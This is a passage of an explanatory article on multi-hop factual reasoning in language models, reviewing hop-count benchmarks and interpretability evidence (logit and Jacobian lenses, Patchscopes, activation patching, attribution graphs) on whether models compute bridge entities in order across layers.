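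The memory scores in *ImplicitHop* may even be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities, but they didn't count how often the names occur together in ordinary text. A model might therefore have learned to link *Jaws* directly with the year Spielberg was born.

Models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters, trained from scratch, on a two-hop question about birth years that took seven short sentences to state in full. None reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing.

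Even the large models struggled with another of Detkov and colleagues' tasks, although the prompt again contained all the information they needed. It listed the connected pairs in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

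This task requires more than following a chain from a film to its director to a year. Each Wikidata relation in the test has one answer, so there is only one path, and words such as "director" identify the relation to follow. In this network, a point has three connections on average, and each leads to several more. The connections also run both ways, so the label the model needs may come first or second in a pair. A point two steps away by one route may also be a direct neighbour, in which case it doesn't count.

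Some of the scores are no better than guessing. In a random network of 55 points with an average of three connections each, about eight points lie exactly two steps from the start and about 13 lie exactly three steps away. A randomly chosen label would therefore be right roughly 14% of the time for two steps and 24% for three. The three models scored between 12% and 24% on three steps, so those scores are no evidence that they traced a path.

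### GPT-6 Astra

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 found a large improvement, especially when the links were in the prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ran the model on tests from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, that measure what models can do without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). In one, the model must follow a series of links given in the prompt. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including those with chains of ten hops.

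Astra can chain fewer steps when it has to recall the facts from memory. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times, with instructions to answer immediately. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any run.

Four of the questions lead to the same chemical element, each adding a step to the start of the one before. The shortest begins with Belgrade. The model has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The second question replaces "Belgrade" with a description, the last national capital down the Danube. The third replaces "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth replaces "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

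| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birth in Ulm is well known, so the fall from 62% to 20% is probably due more to the length of the chain than to gaps in Astra's knowledge. Going back from the Danube to Ulm made little difference. The model may link those two names so closely that the hop adds almost no difficulty, or the difference may be due to chance, since each figure comes from 50 runs.

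Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol. This informal estimate rests on a few handwritten questions, and Subramani warns that the hop counts on the charts may be off by one. Running one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but gives little evidence of how the model would do on others.

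It's also unclear what makes Astra better. Subramani suspects that looping helps, because a second pass through the same layers gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Raschka notes that looping adds hidden computation just as extra layers do, and that a larger model would have much the same effect. A comparison of two commercial models can't separate the effect of looping from the effects of size or training.

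Chaining facts remains oddly hard for Astra given what else it can do without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* suggests that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between eight minutes and an hour. The estimate is shaky because it depends on adding ten imaginary tests with longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. Even so, Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the factual questions that Astra gets wrong.

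### Why scores from different tests don't compare

Comparing Greenblatt's results with Subramani's doesn't show that models gained one or two hops between January and September 2026, because the two tests count hops differently. Many of Greenblatt's questions require the model to add 1900 to a number to get a year, which he doesn't count as a hop. Subramani's questions include counting letters, which may be harder or easier than recalling a fact.

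The choice of facts can change how models compare. When Greenblatt switched to two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. He suspects, without much confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who appeared only in the original questions.

Tests also differ in which questions they count. Suppose a model can recall 90% of the single facts, each independently of the others, and can chain 60% of the pairs in which it recalls both facts. Detkov and colleagues would leave out every question with a fact the model can't recall and report 60%. Greenblatt counts all his questions, so the same model would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%, if it never guessed correctly. Filler could change the score by another ten points or more.

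Progress is easier to measure when models answer the same questions, as GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro did. The clearest way to measure how much Astra improves on earlier models would be to run it on Greenblatt's questions, which anyone can regenerate from his published code.

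## What evidence is there of an intermediate step inside the model?

Answers alone can't show whether a model identified Texas before answering "Austin", so researchers also examine the model's hidden states. They try to read the bridge entity, Texas, from those states, and they change the states to see whether the answer changes too.

### Reading a hidden state

The simplest reading tool is the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to follow atomic numbers through filler text. It applies the model's own final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. That step rescales the state and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to give every token a score, or logit. If *h* is that state and *W* is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

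softmax(W × norm(h)),

where "norm" is the rescaling and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. If "Texas" comes out near the top at a middle layer of the Dallas sentence, the hidden state there resembles one that would make the model write "Texas".

The lens relies on hidden states using the same code in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network but less so in earlier layers, so failing to find "Texas" in an early layer is only weak evidence that the model hasn't represented it there. The lens also reads one token at a time, so it can detect a longer name only by a piece of it, such as "Stevie" for Stevie Wonder.

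Later versions of the logit lens try to correct for differences in how layers encode information. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that is trained to match the model's final output. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic released in July 2026, the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate step. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to a layer's state affect the model's output at that point and later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the lens computes softmax(W × norm(J × h)). The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged. The new lens finds readable content in earlier layers, but roughly the first third of the network remains mostly unreadable.

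Patchscopes, a technique from 2024, uses the model to decode its own hidden states. Researchers copy a hidden state from the Dallas sentence into a different prompt, where it replaces the hidden state of a placeholder word. The new prompt might list a few names with short descriptions and end with the placeholder, so that the model goes on to describe whatever the copied hidden state represents. If it writes "a large state in the southern US", the hidden state carried information about Texas. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can produce a whole name or description.

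But the model keeps computing after it receives the copied state. If that state represents only Dallas, the model may infer Texas while writing the description, even though it didn't do so when processing the original sentence. A more basic limit of both tools is that they can find information the model doesn't use.

### Changing a hidden state

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. A researcher runs a model on the Dallas sentence and on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and saves the hidden states. The researcher then runs the Dallas sentence again, but replaces the state at one layer and one token with the state from the Oakland run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the substituted state contained information that affects the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token shows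 which ones hold such information.

Researchers can also spoil a state instead of replacing it with a meaningful one. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the starting entity, then copied single states from that corrupted run into a normal one. They measured the effect as

effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, patched run).

If a patch lowers the probability of "Austin" from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, its effect is 0.6.

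Such a map shows where the information is but not what it is. A hidden state from the Oakland sentence may represent the city of Oakland, the state of California, the capital Sacramento, or all three, and any of them could lead to the new answer. Patching the lowest layer at the word "Oakland" has nearly the same effect as replacing the word in the question. To show that the answer depends on California in particular, a researcher has to change only the part of the hidden state that represents California, or choose a source prompt that involves California but not Sacramento.

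### Two hops, measured separately

In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues published the first systematic test of both hops. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They compared this with the score after a phrase that doesn't describe him, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model doesn't identify the singer, the name should score higher after the original phrase about half the time. In the smallest model, it did so up to 71% of the time when the song was changed and up to 63%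 when the relation was changed. The 71% came from the last layer. No later layer uses that output, so the name's higher score there can't have helped the model find the answer.

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues had to adjust the model's hidden state to strengthen its recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model that was wrong about Wonder's mother would still pass this test if it made the same mistake on the two-hop prompt.

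Strengthening the recall had the expected effect in about 60% of cases, and both hops passed in about 40%, against 25% by chance. That average is weak evidence of a chain, because if the first hop passed 70% of the time and the second 60%, both would pass 42% of the time even if they were unrelated. But the results varied widely by type of prompt. For up to 23% of prompt types, both hops passed in more than 80% of cases, which is hard to explain by chance.

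Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues thought this might reflect a fundamental limit of the architecture or its training. Since then, much stronger models have answered many more indirect questions without written steps, so any such limit was weaker than it looked in 2024. The test also examined only one route through the network and could have missed a bridge entity whose representation was spread over several tokens or layers.

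### Building an attribution graph

Yang and colleagues had to decide in advance what to look for and where. An attribution graph instead starts from the model's answer and traces what contributed to it. Such tracing is hard with the model's own units because a single unit often responds to several unrelated subjects.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this problem by training a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. This network has far more units than the MLP layers do. The units are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning. Only about a hundred are active at each token. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were very easy for the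 original to predict.

To study a single sentence, the researchers add error terms to the replacement model that make up the difference between its MLP outputs and the original model's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that sentence, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that it uses the same mechanism.

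The attribution graph is a map of this corrected model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible answers. The strength of the connection from a source *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the weight of the connection. For each feature, the incoming connections add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then name the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

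A graph can reveal a step that nobody thought to look for. It can't explain the error terms. It also can't explain why attention moved information from one word to another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Anything the graph suggests about the original model is a hypothesis to test by changing that model.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues did both in March 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement model with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%.

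Some of the active features represented the idea of a capital, and one of them responded to the word "capital" in several languages. Another group represented Texas in contexts such as its law and government, without being specific to Dallas or Austin. A third group, which the researchers called "say a capital", raised the probability of naming some capital city. A fourth, which they called "say Austin", raised the probability of "Austin".

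In the graph, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, with some contribution from the word "state", and the "capital" features activated "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together raised the probability of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features. This is the chain a person would follow, but the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypassed Texas.

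To test whether Haiku itself worked this way, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unaffected. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. So the two inputs to the answer were largely separate, as in the graph.

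They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features from a similar sentence about another place. The word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt.

| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

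A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't produce "Sacramento". The answer can change with the substituted state only if a later part of the network takes the state as an input. This is strong evidence that Haiku can use a bridge entity it has not written down. The substitution doesn't show how much the direct link contributes to the normal answer, because California features at double strength may outweigh that link.

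The swap also doesn't show how Haiku gets from a state to its capital. In the graph, Texas and "say a capital" each raise Austin's score, and their effects add up as in the earlier invented example. If California replaces Texas, the same addition favours Sacramento. The model still passes through the bridge entity, because one of those effects comes from Texas. But the second hop may be closer to adding two associations than to looking up an entry in a table of capitals.

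The researchers trusted the changes in Haiku's answers more than the changes in its features, because their technique holds earlier layers at set values. This guarantees that some of the changes in those layers will agree with the graph, but it doesn't guarantee that Haiku will give the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published only successes. That figure covers many kinds of prompts, including poems and requests for harmful advice, so it doesn't mean that Haiku chains a quarter of indirect questions. A graph may fail only because the tool missed the mechanism. The Dallas sentence shows that a chain can occur in a commercial model, but not how often.

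### From one sentence to many

*Verbalizable Representations* gives better evidence, because it applies one swap to a set of questions. In one example, the model has to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

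They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing a random replacement of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates don't directly measure how often the models chain facts, because a swap can fail either when the model took a shortcut or when the lens captured its representation of the bridge entity only roughly.

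Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" might change the answer only because each pattern contains a trace of the animal's number of legs. The researchers checked this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths in the model. If the concept swap worked only through such a trace, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier.

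In another test, the researchers built a representation of each bridge entity without the lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that hinted at the entity in different ways and asked different questions about it, so that no single answer would dominate the average. They then split the average into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions, although that part made up only 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer on 28%, or 6% when they held the readable part fixed.

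*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found similar effects in a model that takes images as well as text. Each of its 40 test cases showed a national flag and asked about the country's capital, such as which administrative division contains it. Changing the model's representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and also changing its representation of the capital gave better control over that answer. The tests excluded tokens of the final answer from the concepts they changed.

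Swapping one bridge entity for another can change the model's answer. To test whether a model needs such representations at all, Anthropic's researchers removed the strongest patterns that the Jacobian lens found at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that multi-step reasoning performance fell to near zero, while the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. This removed many concepts at once and also damaged summaries and rhyming poems, so it is weaker evidence about the bridge entity than a targeted swap.

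### A readable step can go unused

Finding "Texas" in a hidden state is weak evidence on its own, because a text about Dallas could activate a representation of Texas whether or not the question requires it. The same Anthropic paper gives an example of readable information that affects the output in one task but not another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whether they asked the model to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, the author it named changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

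The model evidently had information about the language in both cases but used different representations of it. Similarly, the lens might detect a bridge entity that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. And if swapping one readable copy of the entity has no effect, the model may still be using another copy that the lens doesn't detect.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a related problem in models that feed hidden states back into themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like intermediate steps from these states, but similar patterns appeared in comparison models that Aswal and colleagues trained without the feedback.

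They also removed the fed-back states altogether. This lowered the accuracy of one model, Coconut, from 98.0% to 97.8% on questions about paths through a network, and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The states hardly mattered for the network questions, although earlier researchers had read meaningful steps from them in both kinds of task. These models were built on GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about Claude. The experiment shows why researchers need a comparison model and an intervention before they count a readable step as part of a mechanism.

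### Can a patch create the step it finds?

Interventions can mislead by forcing a model into a state it would never reach by itself. In the Dallas experiment, researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, though features are normally zero or positive. They also activated "China" at eight times its strength in a sentence that still mentioned Dallas, which is far from normal operation. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, note earlier evidence that changing part of a hidden state can work through dormant pathways, which the model has but doesn't ordinarily use. A successful swap from Texas to California might therefore show that the network can use California to produce an answer, without showing that it used Texas to answer the original question.

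The model gave the right capital for five different substitutes, which would be unlikely if the swaps had merely damaged it. A damaged model might instead repeat itself or name a random city. The swaps could still have activated a dormant pathway that gives the right capital. But in the suppression tests, weakening "Dallas" also weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", which is consistent with the pathway already being active. Swapping in California or Georgia also took much less force than swapping in China, which suggests that US states fit the mechanism the model was already using for that sentence.

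A better reply is to use states that the model has produced itself. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) did this with a looped transformer that answered ten-hop questions. The researchers took the state for an intermediate entity and replaced it with one from another prompt, which had reached the same entity through different relations. In one version they changed only the directions in the hidden state that encode the entity:

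h′ = h + P(h_donor − h),

where *P* keeps those directions and discards the rest. The answer stayed the same in at least 99.5% of cases. It also stayed the same in more than 98% when they replaced the whole state. So the later computation depended on which entity the state represented and hardly at all on how the model had arrived there, which is what chaining requires. The patched model was still in a slightly unnatural state, but every piece of it came from a normal run.

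Kadu and colleagues raise a different problem. Most experiments patch one component at a time, and this can miss ways in which components affect each other. Suppose one component feeds another, which copies its value, and that both are normally 0. If a researcher patches the first to 1, the second follows, so the values are (1, 1). Patching only the second gives (0, 1). Now consider two possible rules for the output:

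y = a + b  and  y = a + b + a × (b − a).

Both rules predict 2 for the first patch and 1 for the second, so these experiments can't distinguish them. The rules differ only if the researcher sets the first component to 1 and holds the second at 0. One rule then predicts 1 and the other predicts 0. In the Dallas sentence, patching Texas alone wouldn't show whether its effect depends on the Dallas features also being active.

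Kadu and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, it was more than ten times as visible when they patched both components together. The danger may often be small in practice, though. When they tested a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small that identifies which of two people receives something, changing an earlier component altered the effect of a later one by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. Results were similar on 24 new prompts. They describe this part of their work as exploratory, and the same may not hold for a chain of facts in a much larger model.

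Another risk is that researchers often estimate the effects of patches, because patching every component of a large model takes a lot of computation. The estimation method, attribution patching, measures how much the output responds to a tiny change and assumes that the response grows proportionally for larger changes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the main source of error is that later parts of the network make the response nonlinear. Their score flags estimates that are likely to be wrong, and their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Estimates are a reasonable way to find candidate components, but a claim about a bridge entity should be based on patches that researchers have run.

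### What would be convincing

No single tool can establish a chain, but each covers some of the others' weaknesses. A good test would begin with questions that have passed the filters for shortcuts, and use a lens or Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity appears. It would then patch that representation with states from ordinary prompts, chosen so that chaining and its rivals predict different answers. For the Dallas sentence, the patches might look like this:

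| Source of the patched state | Answer if the model chains | What the patch checks |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the state containing Houston is" | Austin | Whether any state that represents Texas will do |
| "The governor of the state containing Oakland is" | Sacramento | Whether California works when the source doesn't ask for its capital |
| The same Oakland prompt, patched in at an irrelevant word | Austin | Whether any disturbance changes the answer |

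The second patch is the most informative. An internal state from a question about California's governor is unlikely to contain "Sacramento", so if the model gives that answer, it probably worked it out from California. The same patch should produce "Los Angeles" when the Dallas sentence asks for the state's largest city. In a similar Anthropic test, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps, which also covered months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. These were one-hop prompts that named the original item, so the test shows that the model can use one representation to look up several facts, but not that it had inferred the item itself.

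*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), a study of written reasoning, includes two controls that would also work well in tests for an intermediate step inside the model. One repeats each patch at a random position, and the other patches in an entity from an unrelated problem. If either control changes the answer as often as the real patch does, the result is weak evidence of an intermediate step.

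Researchers would also need to suppress the bridge entity and report the result for every question they tried, including those where they found nothing. If the model then stops giving the right answer, it probably depended on that step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Aswal and colleagues point out that models often have several circuits that can do the same job, so a shortcut may produce the answer when the chain is blocked, even if the chain produced it before.

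## Do the steps happen in order?

Swapping Texas for California shows that a model can use a bridge entity, but it doesn't show at which layer the model finds it. If the steps happen in order, early layers find Texas and later layers look up its capital. Each extra hop would use more layers, which might explain why models that manage two or three hops fail at four. The evidence for this order is good for many two-hop questions and weaker for longer ones.

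### Bridge first, answer later

Biran and colleagues looked for the two hops in six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at two points in sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". One was the end of the starting entity, "Imagine", and the other was the last word, "is". At each point, they noted the first layer where they could read the bridge entity, John Lennon, or the answer, Yoko Ono. These are the averages for questions that four of the models answered correctly:

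| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | Answer readable at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity also came first in the other two models. But Biran and colleagues could read it at "Imagine" in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, so the two averages cover different sets of questions.

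They also blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is", seven layers at a time, to see which layers carry information from the starting entity to the last word. Together with their readings of the last word, the results suggested that this happens mainly in the middle layers. On this account, the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" in the early layers, moves the result to "is" in the middle layers, and identifies Ono in the later layers.

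In three of the six models, Ono became readable at "is" before Lennon did, on average, which doesn't fit a simple relay. In Llama 3 70B, Ono appeared at layer 30.7 and Lennon at 35.2. The model may therefore rely mainly on the representation of Lennon at "Imagine" rather than the copy at "is".

Models trained on invented facts show the order more clearly. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on questions with up to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then swapped in internal states from questions that differed in only one entity of the chain. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second had the most in layers two and three, and later entities mattered in deeper layers. This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn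 to chain facts layer by layer, although a model trained on little besides these facts and questions may learn a more orderly method than one trained on ordinary text.

### When the bridge arrives too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they find the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity did appear later in questions the model got wrong, at layer 11.9 on average instead of 8.9. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so finding it late can't be the whole explanation.

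To test the idea, the researchers saved a word's hidden state from a later layer, then ran the same sentence again and put the saved state into an earlier layer at the same word. This "back-patching" lets the model use its earlier layers again. It corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word.

Those figures are hard to interpret because a failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 combinations. If each had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, 39% of the failures would appear corrected. Luck probably doesn't explain all the corrections, because they clustered in particular layers. At the last word, for example, most came from moving states from upper layers to lower ones. But the extra computation might help for reasons other than giving the model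 access to a missing fact.

Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, tried back-patching on questions that shift a weekday forward twice. As a control, Serval used a state from a question with a different answer. In the first run, moving a state from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 8 percentage points, and moving one from layer 19 to layer 10 beat it by 1. In the second run, the margins were 3 and 9 points. Serval concluded that effects this small do not reliably show where the second hop happens. The model had only three billion parameters, and counting weekdays may work differently from recalling facts about singers.

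Experiments that supply the bridge entity at a chosen layer give better evidence for a deadline. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) inserted a model's own representation of the correct bridge entity into two-hop questions. The second hop began to use it in the middle layers, and an entity inserted later was too late to be used. In a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, blocking attention to the bridge entity from layer 24 onward left the answers intact, so the second hop had finished reading it by then. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the technique, reports a similar pattern on 46 questions, where inserting the first hop's result worked best between layers 6 and 16.

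So a late bridge entity can make a model fail. These experiments don't show how many ordinary failures happen that way.

### Why layers would limit the number of hops

If each hop has to wait for the one before, a deadline for looking up facts limits the length of the chain. Suppose a lookup takes *s* layers and a model can't start one after layer *F*. The first hop starts at layer 0, the second at layer *s*, and hop number *n* at layer (*n* − 1) × *s*. The chain works only if

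(n − 1) × s ≤ F.

If *s* were 7 and *F* were 20, the third hop would start at layer 14 and the fourth would have to start at layer 21, which is past *F*. The model would handle three hops and fail at four, however well it had learned the facts. Greenblatt found much the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro.

A real model wouldn't have such a sharp cut-off. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that two eight-billion-parameter models need to recall a fact. The sets often skipped layers, and different sets could retrieve the same fact. A late layer may therefore be able to help retrieve a fact that an earlier layer usually supplies. A looped network would also have more chances to retrieve it, because it runs the same layers repeatedly.

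Yao and colleagues proved that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops in some cases. If *k* is the number of hops and *L* the number of layers, their result is

L ≥ k ÷ (8 × p × d × H),

where *p* is the number of bits used to store each value, *d* is the length of the hidden state and *H* is the number of attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information between words. The proof relies on the order of words in the question. The relations come before the name, so the model must pass on enough information about all of them for the last few words to work out the answer, and each layer can carry only so many bits. The result assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the name, and it holds for some sets of relations but not all.

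This proof can't explain why models fail at four hops. The smallest GPT-2 has a hidden state of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads. With 16 bits per number, the formula's denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12 = 1,179,648, so a model of this size needs a second layer under the formula only when a question has more than a million hops. Any practical limit must come from how models learn to use their layers.

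If models chain facts layer by layer, questions with more hops should use the later layers more. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign of this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which tested 20 questions for each number of hops. The layers that most affected the rest of the answer were no deeper for longer chains, and the second half of the network seemed mainly to refine the choice of the next word. But they averaged over several words of each answer, which could hide what happened before the first word.

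Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided that problem by using one-word answers. They gave models short stories about family relations and asked how two of the people were related. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, good answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. But the stories contained all the facts, so the test shows how models combine relations in a prompt and gives little evidence of how late they can recall a fact from memory.

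### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu and colleagues challenged the sequential account in January 2026. They tested GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and whose single facts it also knew. Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became readable:

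| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting entity | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. If the model had to find every bridge entity in turn, the answer should have become readable last.

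The answer comes first in many individual two-hop questions, though not on average. Among the Llama 3 questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

In GPT-J, by contrast, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average at every question length, and by about four layers on four-hop questions. *ACE* (2025) also found that units in GPT-J became active in sequence along a chain of facts. In Llama 3, the inversion shrank when Liu and colleagues kept only the Patchscopes descriptions most similar to the question, removing most of them. For four-hop questions, the average layer was then 5.9 for the bridge entity and 5.8 for the answer under one version of the filter, and 5.9 and 5.1 under another.

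### Recalling widely and then selecting

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by arguing that early layers recall related facts at every word of the question, and attention in later layers then selects the answer. By the last word, the model has processed all the relations and can retrieve likely answers even if it hasn't identified the bridge entities.

To complete "The birthplace of the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that takes the steps in order first finds Lennon, then uses Lennon to find Ono and Ono to find Tokyo. If the model instead recalls many associations at once, "Imagine" might bring up Lennon, the Beatles, Liverpool, Ono and New York together, while "birthplace" makes cities more likely. Tokyo could already be among the candidates before the model has identified Lennon. Later attention would have to select Tokyo over Liverpool, which has a stronger link to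 the song but is Lennon's birthplace rather than Ono's.

Liu and colleagues allow for both chaining and direct recall. With only these two routes, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

P(correct) = P(chain) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct) × P(direct recall succeeds).

Suppose a model chains 70% of the time and gets each hop right 80% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it recalls the answer directly and is right half the time. On two-hop questions, it reaches the right answer by chaining in 0.7 × 0.8² = 45% of cases and by direct recall in 15%, so direct recall supplies a quarter of its correct answers. On four-hop questions, chaining gives the right answer in 0.7 × 0.8⁴ = 29% of cases, and the share from direct recall rises to about a third. Direct recall would therefore account for a larger share of correct answers on longer questions even if the model chained just as often.

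This account also explains back-patching differently. Moving a late state into an early layer might strengthen the right candidate, without giving a delayed second hop more time. The success of back-patching therefore can't decide between the two accounts, but other experiments could:

| Experiment on the "Imagine" question | If the steps happen in order | If the model recalls and selects |
|---|---|---|
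| Read the hidden states | Lennon, then Ono, then Tokyo | Tokyo may appear at any point |
| Replace Lennon with another performer | The birthplace of that performer's spouse | Often still Tokyo |
| Remove information about "Imagine" from the early layers at "is" | Little effect | Tokyo becomes less likely |
| Ask a question whose starting entity and answer never appear together in training | The model can still succeed | The model has no direct link to recall |

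### How much does early readability show?

Liu and colleagues' main evidence comes from the first kind of experiment, but an answer can become readable early in several ways without the model using it.

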